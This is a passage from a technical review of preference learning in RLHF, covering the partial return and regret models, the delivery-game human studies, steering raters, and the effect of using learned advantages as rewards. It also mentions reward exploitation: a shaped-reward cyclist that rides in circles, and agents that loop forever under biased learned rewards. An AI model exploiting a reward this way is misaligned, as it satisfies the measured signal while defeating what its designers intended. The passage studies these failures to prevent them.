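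Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones, but they warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show what happens if the form is unknown. In their example, a rater prefers outcome A to B 70 per cent of the time, B to C 80 per cent of the time, and A to C 90.3 per cent of the time. The logistic rule fits these figures if A, B and C have rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another choice curve, made of straight lines, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now compare getting B for certain with a 61 per cent chance of A and a 39 per cent chance of C. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second, so the best action depends on the choice curve. (The printed proof has the two percentages the wrong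 way round, which would make B the better choice in both cases.)

Wang and colleagues also show that if the curve is known and never becomes too flat, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use comparisons to find a nearly optimal policy, with no more experience of the environment than it would need with ordinary rewards. Their upper bound on the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the curve's smallest slope. This fits the gamble example, where the logistic curve is almost flat at a difference of 9 or 11.

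Human mistakes may not measure the strength of a preference so neatly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better answer nearly every time in both cases, so the logistic rule would treat the two improvements as about equally important. Real datasets also tend to compare each pair only once, so they don't directly measure how often people would choose either answer.

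Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one language model response with another, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts were more tightly clustered than the logistic rule implies. A model trained on them predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices alone. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of answer. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, the result suggests that people can provide information about the strength of their preferences that their choices leave out.

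Knox and colleagues call reliance on one exact form of noise "an undesirable crutch". That criticism seems fair for the gamble, although perfectly consistent raters are rare. The constant shift and the missing discount factor are more serious objections to partial return because they don't depend on how consistent the rater is.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem guarantees that the answers determine the *optimal* policies, but a trained network may not be able to represent any of them. Training then has to favor some mistakes over others. Whitfill and Slocum describe two language models. One corrects a medical error worth 100 units of utility, and the other makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, though the first is far more useful. They prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from such win-or-lose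 data.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion for models that can't tailor their strategy to every query. Even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons, the best achievable model can outperform the trained one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of available strategies. The problem can persist with noise if the odds of each choice follow the ratio of the utilities instead of the logistic rule. A small number of numerical ratings is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor.

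Neither paper discusses regret, but noiseless one-step comparisons of regret have the same weakness. They can show that the medical error is worse than either stylistic flaw alone, but not that it is worse than both together. The regret model can recover how bad each mistake is only if the noise follows a known rule, so here it depends on the same assumption as partial return.

The theorem also doesn't cover finite data, which Knox and colleagues tested on 100 randomly generated grid worlds. They fitted each preference model to answers generated by that same model. With 3 comparisons, the regret model led to nearly optimal policies in 51 worlds and the partial return model in 41. These counts rose to 90 and 80 with 100 comparisons, and to 96 and 91 with 3,000. The difference in average return was statistically significant with 10 or more comparisons. These datasets already included the remedy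 for constant shifts, and partial return did worse without it.

Partial return therefore succeeded in most of these worlds, even though it isn't identifiable. The counterexamples prove that it fails in some tasks, but they don't show how common such tasks are. In a separate test on 30 worlds with noiseless answers, regret did better than partial return with clips of up to six steps and about as well with clips of 20 steps.

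Finally, the definition of identifiability and Hejna and colleagues' convergence theorem for CPL both assume that the answers come from the model the learner uses to interpret them. Suppose a rater in the gamble instead judges by results, always preferring winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. The regret model gives winning and losing the same regret, so no reward function can reproduce these answers. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit under the logistic rule makes gambling and playing safe equally good, whether winning is worth 9, 11 or 1,000.

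## Tests of whether people judge by regret

Proofs about raters who judge by regret matter only if real people judge in a similar way. This is hard to check because both models predict preferences from a reward function, and researchers can't observe a rater's reward function. Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a driving game, teaching people its rewards and asking which of two drives they preferred. Since the researchers knew the rewards, they could calculate each model's predictions and compare them with the answers.

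### The delivery game

A yellow van moves one cell at a time around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either ends the episode. An ordinary step gives −1 for fuel, or −2 on brick. Some cells contain a coin that stays in place and adds 1, which at best cancels the fuel penalty. Others contain a roadblock, which subtracts an extra 1. If the van drives at a house or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is and still gets the fuel penalty. From every cell, the best plan leads to the destination.

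The subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The instructions avoided the words "reward" and "return", gave every amount in dollars and told subjects to make as much money as possible. Between instructions, the subjects drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and they finished with two episodes on the map used in the study. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of drives. In one pair, one van doubles back and hits a sheep while the other runs into a roadblock. Subjects could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

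They also excluded 93 of the 143 subjects, 58 for scoring too low on a quiz about the rules and another 35 for at least once preferring hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 comparisons of 1,245 different pairs.

Nearly 30 million pairs of three-step drives are possible on this map, so the results depend on which pairs people see. In a first round, Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs for which the two models predict different choices, as can happen when a van picks up coins while moving away from the destination.

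The first round turned out to be useless for learning with the partial return model, which produced policies worse than random driving. The two drives in a pair always had the same number of fuel-burning steps, so the answers couldn't show whether a step costs money or earns it. This is the constant-shift problem again. The researchers then collected a second round for the sole purpose of helping the partial return model. In some of the new pairs, only one drive ended the episode. In others, both drives ended it but one did so a step or two earlier, after which the van sat in a final state with zero reward. (The paper counts 1,437 comparisons in the first round and 311 in the second, but the total of 1,812 implies 375.)

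### How well each model predicted the answers

Knox and colleagues put the taught rewards into each model's formula and fitted only the scale of the rewards. They fitted it to nine tenths of the answers, measured the cross-entropy loss on the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth. They also fitted the more general model, which has adjustable weights on the start value, partial return and end value. The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the recorded answer.

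| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed (always 50 per cent) | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Adjustable weights | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicts better than partial return, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since an answer of "same" adds at least 0.69 whatever the model predicts. Partial return achieves about half of the adjustable model's improvement over guessing, and regret achieves about five sixths.

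Small differences per answer also add up: together, the 1,812 answers are roughly 10³⁷ times as probable under the regret model as under the partial return model. This figure overstates how certain the result is, because many of the answers came from the same person and aren't independent.

Knox and colleagues also tested whether people notice where a drive starts and ends, which a better fit doesn't show by itself. To isolate this effect, they looked at pairs with the same difference in partial return. Two groups, with differences of −1 and −2, had enough suitable pairs. In both, people tended to prefer the drive that improved the van's position more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a result this strong would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.0001).

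With the adjustable model's weight on partial return set to 1, its weight on the end value was 0.94 and its weight on the start value was −0.53. The regret model assumes 1 and −1, and the partial return model assumes 0 and 0. People therefore gave the end of a drive almost the full weight that regret requires, but gave the start only about half. In the corridor, a rater with these weights would have a 69 per cent chance of preferring the walk from cell 2 to cell 4 over the walk from cell 0 to cell 2. The regret model predicts 50 per cent, and a rater who ignores the start would have an 88 per cent chance.

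Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance that people answer at random, as Christiano and colleagues had done. It made no difference to any of the losses.

### A shortcut for calculating regret

A learning algorithm isn't given the rewards, so it has to infer them from people's answers. With the regret model, it must also re-estimate V\* and Q\* as its reward estimates change. Solving the whole game again after each small change would be very slow.

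Knox and colleagues avoid this with successor features, an existing technique that separates what a policy does from what its actions are worth. It requires a linear reward function, which means that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of known features:

r(s, a, s′) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Each φ is a feature of the step, such as whether the van hit a roadblock, and each w is the weight on that feature. The learner is given the features and has to find the weights. The delivery game has six features.

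A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. They don't depend on how the reward function weights the features. To get the policy's value under any reward function, the algorithm multiplies each total by that feature's weight and adds the results.

Consider two policies in the corridor, "always right" and "always left", and two features, steps taken and arrivals at the goal. From cell 2, the first policy accumulates about 3 steps and 1 arrival. The second never reaches the goal, so its total is finite only with discounting. With the γ of 0.999 that Knox and colleagues used for this purpose, it accumulates 1,000 steps and no arrivals. If a step is worth −1 and an arrival 0, the policies have values of −3 and −1,000. If a step is worth +1 instead, the values are 3 and 1,000. The best available value therefore changes from −3 to 1,000, and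 the algorithm finds the new value with two multiplications.

The algorithm estimates V\* as the highest value among a collection of such policies. It estimates Q\* in the same way, using the totals that follow a particular first action. In the corridor, going left from cell 2 and then always right takes 5 steps, so with a reward of −1 per step, the regret of going left is −3 − (−5) = 2, as before. The algorithm replaces the strict maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the largest value. This makes the loss change smoothly with the rewards, so ordinary gradient-based training can adjust them to fit the answers.

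No policy can do better than the optimal one, so the maximum over the collection never overestimates the true value, but it can be far too low if no policy in the collection suits the current prices. For the delivery game, Knox and colleagues drew prices at random, solved the game for each set and kept every new policy. They stopped when 300 draws in a row had produced nothing new, which left them with 70 sets of prices. They removed any policy that was also optimal under the true rewards, because a real learner wouldn't start with an optimal policy.

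The method worked on a small grid, but the loss repeatedly fell and then spiked during training, so the researchers kept the best reward function from the whole run instead of the last one. A larger task would also require suitable features and a sufficiently varied collection of policies. Knox and colleagues suggest several sources for these, including policies learned from demonstrations, but didn't test them.

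### From answers to driving

The final test of a learned reward function is how well the van drives with it. Knox and colleagues scored each policy by its average true return, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. They called anything above 0.9 near-optimal.

In simulations on 100 random grids, the regret model's lead over the partial return model came from a minority of the grids. With 3,000 comparisons, both models were near-optimal in 88 grids, only regret in 8, only partial return in 3, and neither in 1.

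The gap between regret and partial return was wider when rewards were random. Another set of simulations put the earlier gamble in a larger setting. Some final cells gave one of two rewards with equal probability, while a safe final cell gave a reward of 50. Regret led to near-optimal driving in every grid. When the risky cells gave either 1,000 or −50, an average of 475, partial return failed in all ten grids, with or without noise in the answers. When they gave 100 or −1,000, partial return failed in all ten grids with noiseless answers and succeeded in all ten with noisy ones.

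Knox and colleagues tested the effect of having the wrong model of the rater by training each model on answers generated by the other. The regret model did worse when trained on partial return answers than the partial return model did when trained on regret answers. A developer who expects raters to add up rewards therefore has some reason not to switch to the regret model.

For the human answers, the researchers randomly divided the 1,812 comparisons into equal parts and trained on each part separately. With parts of about 180 comparisons or more, both models always reached near-optimal driving, and the regret model had the higher average return in every part except three of the ten with about 180 comparisons. With parts of about 90, 36 or 18 comparisons, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often. The difference in returns was statistically significant at every size tested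 except the smallest (p = 0.076).

Partial return did well here because of the second round. Without it, partial return scored −12.7 on the full set of first-round answers, far below random driving, while regret scored 0.999. Removing only the pairs in which a drive ended early had the same effect. Using those pairs also requires assuming that people regard the time after an episode as worth exactly zero, which the answers can't confirm. Knox and colleagues point out that this could be wrong if finishing one job frees the agent to start another.

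The adjustable model predicted people's answers best, but it didn't produce better driving than the regret model with any amount of human data. A model that describes raters more accurately isn't necessarily better for learning from their answers, perhaps because the adjustable model has more to estimate.

The researchers also tested the rewards learned from human answers on 100 new maps with the same prices. With some amounts of data, rewards learned using partial return failed about twice as often as those learned using regret, but the difference was never statistically significant. This is the study's weakest result for regret, and it matters in practice because people usually want a learned reward to work in more than one place.

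### One game with borrowed goals

Later work relies heavily on this dataset. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites it as the reason not to simulate human answers with partial return on short segments. The paper compares entire trajectories instead, although this makes it harder to tell which steps deserve credit.

The subjects had just driven the map themselves and learned to plan profitable routes on it, so they were well prepared to judge where a drive was heading. A rater watching an unfamiliar robot may have a much vaguer idea of what could happen next or what the robot can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes that people's preferences depend partly on their beliefs about an agent's abilities, and neither of the two models includes such beliefs.

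The researchers also assigned the subjects' goals. This made the test possible, but the study provides little evidence about people who judge by their own standards. Evidence from other settings is hard to interpret because those standards are often unknown. In a small robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers compare simulated behaviour and reports that in some comparisons most of them preferred the segment with the lower return, because a high-scoring segment can look clumsy. The volunteers may have been judging by something like regret. They may also have cared about grace, which the programmed reward left out, in which case their choices would not be evidence against either model of preference.

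A more specific worry is that the 2022 subjects, whose answers fitted regret, may have already met the concept during practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that the first of their own experiments followed the 2022 procedure. In that experiment, every subject saw an "opportunity cost" while practising, explained as the least money lost by not taking the best route, which is the same thing as regret. The control group's data may even be the 2022 dataset itself, since both had 50 subjects over two rounds and 375 comparisons in the second.

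Control groups in the next experiments make this explanation less convincing. These subjects saw only the "score so far", which is partial return, and were told nothing about regret. A noise-free version of the regret model still predicted 69 per cent of their answers, compared with 54 per cent for partial return. People's tendency to judge by regret therefore doesn't seem to depend on the display, at least in this game.

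### Fitting people to the model

If people don't quite follow the formula in the algorithm, a developer can look for a better formula or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach in a study they put online in 2025 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Each experiment had a control group and two groups that the researchers tried to steer, usually one towards partial return and one towards regret.

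The table gives the percentage of answers that the noise-free version of each model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| Method | Partial return: control | Partial return: steered | Regret: control | Regret: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
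| Rewording the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

In the first experiment, the screen displayed each drive's partial return or its regret next to the animation. Subjects answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" without being told to use the numbers. Each group in the first round had 39 to 43 people. Both displays had large, statistically significant effects on the answers. The steered answers also led to near-optimal driving more often than the control answers for nearly all dataset sizes.

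Some of the apparent effect may come from differences in the pairs each group compared. Second-round pairs, in which one drive ends early, made up 46 per cent of the comparisons in the partial return group and 41 per cent in the regret group, but only 21 per cent in the control group. If those pairs are easier to predict, the two steered groups would appear to follow their intended preference models more closely than they did. The method also can't be used in practice, because displaying the true regret requires the reward function that the developer is trying to learn.

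**Training.** The second experiment avoided both problems. Three groups of ten people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, judged the same 500 pairs with no numbers on the screen. Beforehand, the steered groups learned to calculate their quantity, did exercises with feedback and practised on 18 pairs. The researchers also told them what to ignore. The partial return group, for example, learned to ignore whether a van looked likely to score more later.

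The regret group learned a simpler quantity than regret, the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. This was enough to compare two drives by regret because both started from the same cell, so the start value cancelled out. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether people underweight the start value, as they seemed to do in 2022.

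Training raised accuracy by 22 percentage points for partial return and by 7 for regret, which had much less room to improve. For driving, regret training led to better learned rewards than no training, while partial return training led to worse ones, even though it brought the answers much closer to the algorithm's formula.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the constant-shift problem, because this dataset had too few of the pairs that solve it. When they added 50 such pairs, labeled using the partial return formula, the learned rewards improved for every group. Getting people to follow a preference model therefore does not help much if the answers it prescribes lack the information needed to identify the reward.

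Real raters would train on one task and then judge another, where nobody knows the reward function. To imitate this, new groups of ten people trained on the delivery game and then judged routes in a game about a spaceship returning to Earth, which had different prices. Partial return training carried over to the new game, with an improvement of 26 points. Regret training had no measurable effect on the answers, possibly because of the fatigue the subjects reported.

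The control group's answers matched regret 73 per cent of the time without training. Oddly, the regret-trained group's answers still produced better learned rewards than the control group's. Each group had ten people and there was no significance test on the driving results, so the difference may be due to chance.

The simplest method was to reword the question people answered. Each group of nine people answered either the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", the question about immediate outcomes (partial return), or the question about better decision-making (regret). The partial return wording raised accuracy by 10 points, a significant change, while the regret wording barely affected it. Both wordings led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did, but this difference was again not tested for significance.

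Uneven exclusions also weaken some of these small experiments. The researchers excluded people who failed the quiz or preferred hitting a sheep. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The statistical tests also count each answer separately, although each group's answers came from only nine or ten people.

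The last experiment used the grid with random tunnels, where regret and the change in expected return can differ. In the control group of ten people, the change in expected return predicted 68 per cent of the answers and regret predicted 66 per cent. The difference is far too small to settle whether people forgive a good decision that turns out badly.

Rewording the question didn't establish whether people judge by regret either. The wording meant to favour regret lowered the regret model's accuracy from 66 to 61 per cent, though not significantly. The wording meant to favour the change in expected return significantly improved the regret model's fit, measured by cross-entropy. In the earlier wording experiment, the researchers had chosen their questions by voting among themselves, and the result suggests that experts can't reliably guess how people will understand a sentence.

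### A different preference or a different answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people turn rewards into answers without changing their reward functions. This is plausible in the delivery game, where everyone learned the same reward values and passed a quiz on them. Each model also best fitted the group trained in it. If training had only taught people the reward values more thoroughly, both models should have best fitted the same group, the one that was taught better.

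The trained subjects' opinions support this reading. After the experiment, they rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for never to 7 for always. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. In the spaceship game, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8. People trained in partial return had followed a rule they often didn't agree with, so the training apparently hadn't changed their view of which drive was better.

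During the main part of the training experiment, the partial return group also answered a different question, "which path has the highest score so far?", whose correct answer doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. The group's 75 per cent accuracy therefore largely measures how well people can estimate a total. Showing subjects a number or rewording a question influences them more subtly, because they still report a judgement.

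Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, question whether there is always an underlying preference to protect. They cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from cues in the situation. The wording of a question then helps create the preference people report. They say this is common in the value judgements that matter most for AI alignment. The delivery game is at the opposite extreme, since its subjects had a price list. It couldn't have revealed a change in what people care about, because its subjects had no stake in the van beyond the goal they had been given.

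## Treating regret-based judgements as rewards

If raters judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes they add up rewards may still fit their answers well, but the function it learns isn't a reward function. In a 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues worked out what such an algorithm learns and what happens when a developer uses that function as a reward to train a policy.

### An advantage function under another name

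Under both preference models, a segment's score is a sum of one number per step:

g(σ) = h(s₀, a₀) + h(s₁, a₁) + … + h(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

h is the reward if raters judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage, A\*, if they judge by regret. A standard reward learner finds the h that makes the recorded answers most probable, so when raters judge by regret, it learns an estimate of A\*, written Â\*.

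In the corridor, the learner would learn values of 0 for going right and −2 or −1 for going left, instead of the true reward of −1 for every step. The developer treats these numbers as rewards and runs a reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise their sum.

Someone who knew that the numbers were advantages could skip that step and have the agent act greedily, taking the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state. Knox and colleagues compare the two approaches, using the same Â\* for both.

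### Why an exact A\* is harmless

Suppose first that the learner has found A\* exactly. No advantage is above 0, so with advantages as rewards, no sequence of actions can earn more than 0 in total. An agent can earn exactly 0 by always choosing the best action, so the optimal value of every state is 0.

Since the next state is always worth 0, the value of an action is just its reward:

Q\*(s, a) = A\*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A\*(s, a)

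The best action under the mistaken reward is therefore the one with the highest advantage. That action is also the best under the true reward, so the mistake doesn't change the set of optimal policies.

The agent's discount factor also no longer matters. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 a step later, a rater with a γ of 0.9 favours waiting. An agent trained on that rater's advantages will wait even if its own γ is 0, meaning it considers only the next step, because the advantages already include the value the rater places on later rewards. Knox and colleagues use this point to reinterpret the training of chatbots, which in effect sets γ to 0.

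A\* is also an unusually easy reward to learn from. Researchers often add rewards to a task to guide an agent towards its goal, which is called reward shaping, but the agent may pursue the added rewards instead. In one early experiment, a simulated cyclist received a reward for making progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles to collect it repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this with potential shaping, which Skalse and colleagues later used in their work on lotteries. If Φ(s) is the number, or potential, of state s, the reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

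r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ = 1, the additions sum to zero around any loop, so an agent gets no extra reward for riding in circles. Ng and colleagues proved that these additions never change the optimal policies, and that any other kind can change them in some task.

They singled out the optimal value V\* as an especially useful potential. In the corridor, this choice makes the reward for going right from cell 2 equal to −1 + (−2) − (−3) = 0, and the reward for going left equal to −1 + (−4) − (−3) = −2. These are the optimal advantages. In a task that involves chance, the shaped reward varies with the random outcome of each step, and A\* is its average.

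Ng and colleagues wrote that using V\* as the shaping potential leaves "a particularly easy value function to learn", since every state then has a value of 0. Normally nobody can do this, because anyone who knew V\* would already have nearly solved the task. Raters who judge by regret supply the equivalent of this shaping through their answers.

### How a constant error creates loops

A real learner has only an estimate of A\*, and adding a constant to every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length. The learner may therefore overestimate or underestimate every advantage by the same amount. Adding a constant to the reward can change the optimal policy because a constant isn't a difference in potential.

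Suppose that every estimate in the corridor is 1.5 too high. Moving right then earns 1.5, and moving left loses 0.5, except in cell 0, where it earns 0.5. An agent in cell 4 can enter the goal, collect 1.5 and finish, or it can step back to cell 3 and return to cell 4 for a total of 1, and repeat this indefinitely. Without discounting, the best policy is never to enter the goal. An error of 0.5 would not cause this problem, because each round trip would still lose 1.

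Advantage estimates that are too low also cause errors when the agent should keep going. When the corridor's true reward is +1 per step and γ is 0.9, the agent should stay out of the goal. Entering it from cell 4 has an advantage of −9, while every other action has an advantage of 0. If every estimate is 2 too low, wandering forever is worth −20 and entering the goal is worth −11, so the agent ends the episode as soon as it can.

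A greedy agent makes neither mistake, because it only compares actions within a state, and adding the same amount to every action's score doesn't change which is highest.

The two approaches produce the same behaviour if the highest estimate in every state is exactly 0, by the same argument as for the exact A\*. This holds even if Â\* is wrong about which action is best, in which case both agents make the same mistake. Knox and colleagues checked this in 90 small grid worlds by subtracting the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates for that state. The two approaches then performed identically.

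They don't recommend this correction in practice. A developer who is sure that raters judge by regret can have the agent act greedily instead, which is simpler. If the raters judge by partial return, the correction can destroy the information in the learned reward. In the original corridor, the learner would correctly assign −1 to both actions in every cell, and the correction would turn all of these into 0. The agent would then have no reason to reach the goal.

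### Adding steps after the end

Knox and colleagues prefer to fix the problem by changing the data, as they did in the second round of the delivery game. A segment that reaches the goal early continues in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every step has a reward of 0.

These extra steps give the learner a fixed zero to compare with. Suppose one agent enters the goal from cell 4 and then rests for two steps, while another walks from cell 0 to cell 3. Both acted optimally, so a rater who judges by regret has no preference. If the learner's estimate for every ordinary step is 1.5 too high, the segments score 1.5 and 4.5, and the learner predicts a 95 per cent chance that the rater prefers the second. To fit the rater's even split, the learner has to bring this constant error down towards zero. Without the resting steps, both segments would contain three ordinary steps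 and the error would cancel.

Knox and colleagues tested the remedy in 30 randomly generated grid worlds, with noiseless preferences computed from regret. Each segment consisted of three random actions from a random starting cell. For the version without absorbing transitions, they discarded any segment that ended before its last step and drew another.

Adding the transitions greatly improved the performance of agents trained with Â\* as their reward. The improvement was statistically significant for every dataset except the smallest, which had 300 comparisons (p < 0.0007). Adding them barely affected greedy agents. The caption to the paper's graph appears to swap the two methods, but the main text is clear. Noisy preferences gave a similar pattern, with smaller gaps between the methods.

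The averages understate how badly the uncorrected agents could fail, because the researchers counted any score below −1 as −1 so that a few extremely low scores wouldn't dominate the results. A policy that never finishes can score −1,000 or even −10,000, while random behaviour scores 0. On their conference poster, they describe performance without the remedy as potentially "catastrophically poor".

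The transitions also moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, as intended, but not all the way, so some bias towards or against finishing can remain. Knox and colleagues call collecting data like this an "uncommon modification" and suspect that its absence helps explain why so many researchers give every episode the same fixed length.

### Which loops matter

When the highest estimates were near 0, the two approaches usually performed about equally well. Knox and colleagues looked for a pattern in 90 grids, each three or five cells high and one or two wide. The best policy ends the episode in 60 of them and continues forever in the other 30.

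They concluded that the differences depend on the most profitable loop, meaning the path back to its own starting state that collects the most learned reward. If that loop has a positive total, an agent trained by reinforcement learning will never finish, because it can go round forever and collect unlimited reward. If the total is negative, the agent will finish, because going round forever would cost it without limit. The table lists the approach that should do at least as well as the other in each case. (The paper's own table has the entries the other way round, which contradicts its explanation.)

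| Most profitable loop | Task that should end | Task that should continue |
|---|---|---|
| Positive total | Greedy | Reinforcement learning |
| Negative total | Reinforcement learning | Greedy |

Reinforcement learning can do better than acting greedily because it accounts for rewards beyond the next step. Suppose that the estimates for the corridor wrongly favour going left in cell 3, with −0.1 for left and −0.3 for right. In cells 2 and 4, they correctly favour going right, at −0.1. A greedy agent that starts in cell 2 will move between cells 2 and 3 forever. For an agent that sums these estimates, each round trip adds −0.2, while going from cell 3 to the goal adds −0.4 only once, so it goes right in cell 3 despite the lower immediate reward.

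To test the pattern, Knox and colleagues ran both approaches on 90 grids with 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, segments of one or two steps, and noisy or noiseless answers. This gave 1,080 runs. The approaches performed differently in only 75 of them, and the loop correctly predicted the better approach in 73 of those. In the other two, both were near-optimal and differed by less than 0.1.

The test seems to have used the same grids that suggested the pattern, so the result is less independent than it looks. But the reasoning about loops is sound for any undiscounted, deterministic task, so the close match isn't surprising. It is harder to predict whether the loop's total reward will be positive or negative. Knox and colleagues couldn't explain what determines the sign, and describe the resulting bias as arbitrary. A developer could calculate which loop in a small grid has the highest total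 reward, but would still have to know whether the task ought to end.

### Faster learning from the wrong reward

If the shaping argument is right, an agent should learn faster from A\* than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of Q\* for every action in every state. After each step, their version replaced the estimate for the action just taken with the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. All estimates started at 0.

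In the corridor, with A\* as the reward, the value of the next state starts at 0 and stays there. The agent learns the correct value of an action the first time it tries it, so ten tries are enough to learn all the action values. With the true reward, the estimates also start at 0, but the correct value of cell 0 is −5. The correct values have to spread back from the goal one cell at a time over repeated visits.

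The experiment covered 100 random grid worlds, with up to 1,600 practice episodes in each. Agents learned fastest from the exact A\*, more slowly from an Â\* fitted to 100,000 noiseless comparisons, and slowest from the true reward. All these differences were significant (p < 0.00003). The greedy agent did better than all three because it already had its policy and needed no practice.

The algorithm's settings may have favoured the learned rewards. The researchers tuned these settings on ten examples of Â\* known to lead to optimal behaviour, and the paper reports no separate tuning for the true reward. The dataset was also far larger than the 1,812 human answers in the delivery game. A rougher estimate would provide less helpful shaping, and its errors could outweigh the benefit.

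### Why the standard method often works

Knox and colleagues offer these results as a possible explanation for why developers have had so much success with partial return, even if it describes people's preferences poorly. They suggest that the algorithm learns something close to A\*, and that using A\* as a reward does little harm once the problem of finishing has been dealt with.

Two results from their earlier study fit this account. The partial return model could learn from the human answers only when some drives ended early. It also did better than the regret model when each model was given answers from raters who did not judge the way it assumed. We would expect this difference if treating advantages as rewards does little harm to learning.

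The explanation is still unproven for human raters. The preferences in the 2023 experiments all came from the regret formula, with A\* calculated almost exactly, which was possible only because the grids were small. The people in the delivery game gave the start of a drive only about half the weight that the regret formula gives it. A function fitted to their answers would be neither a reward function nor exactly an advantage function, and no theorem guarantees that maximising it is harmless.

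*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* nevertheless treats it as established that a reward learned from regret-based preferences approximates A\* and that maximising it leads to an equivalent optimal policy. The second claim is true of an exact A\*, but whether it holds for an estimate depends on the errors. The paper uses CPL for such preferences anyway, to avoid the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

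This analysis is also an argument against the standard method. If raters judge by regret, the second stage uses computing time and practice in the environment to find a policy that the first stage has already provided, and it can introduce a new bias about finishing. Hejna and colleagues call this "a vast, unnecessary computational expense". In their conference slides, Knox and colleagues ask whether developers should use Â\* as a reward and answer "No!", but add that the results weren't as bad as they had expected.

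Acting greedily works only if the learned numbers are advantages. If the rater in the corridor judges by partial return, both actions get −1 in every cell, and a greedy agent has no basis for choosing between them. Reinforcement learning on the same numbers would find the goal, provided that the absorbing transitions had fixed the constant. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the standard method can perform well whichever way people judge. A developer who doesn't know how the raters judge may reasonably run the second stage in case the learned numbers aren't advantages.

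Advantages also depend on the environment in which people judged the behaviour. If someone moves the goal from cell 5 to cell 0, a reward of −1 per step still describes the task. Rerunning reinforcement learning with that reward will teach the agent to go left, whereas the old advantages will keep sending it right. Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation to changed environments as one reason to learn a true reward function. Under the regret model, learning one requires their slower algorithm.

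Finally, an agent in a grid world can easily compare the advantages of its four actions and choose the highest, but other agents may have too many actions to compare one by one. A robot arm with continuous motor commands has infinitely many. It would need a way to turn the advantages into a policy, or to learn the policy without estimating the advantages first.

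## How contrastive preference learning turns regret into a policy loss

CPL trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so it does not need to search for the highest advantage. Hejna and colleagues replace the optimal advantage in the regret model with the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities. The replacement is exact only if "optimal" has the slightly different meaning used in entropy-regularised reinforcement learning.

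### A bonus for randomness

An ordinary optimal policy typically takes a single action in each state, so its probabilities contain very little information about advantages. In the corridor, the optimal policy goes right with probability 1 whether a step to the left loses 2 units of reward or 200. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, add that the chosen action doesn't vary smoothly with the reward.

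Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning pays the agent a bonus for acting randomly. The entropy of a policy in state s is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), with the sum running over the actions. It is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and log 2, about 0.69, if it tosses a fair coin between two actions. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

where α, the temperature, sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Researchers mostly use the bonus to encourage exploration and to stop an agent from settling too early on a poor policy. CPL needs it for a different reason, which is that the best policy under this objective has probabilities that reveal the advantages.

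This best policy is the soft-optimal policy, π\*. Its values V\* and Q\* include the entropy bonuses the agent will collect later. For a given state and its action values, the best probabilities and the resulting state value are

π\*(a|s) = exp(Q\*(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q\*(s, b)/α)

V\*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q\*(s, b)/α)

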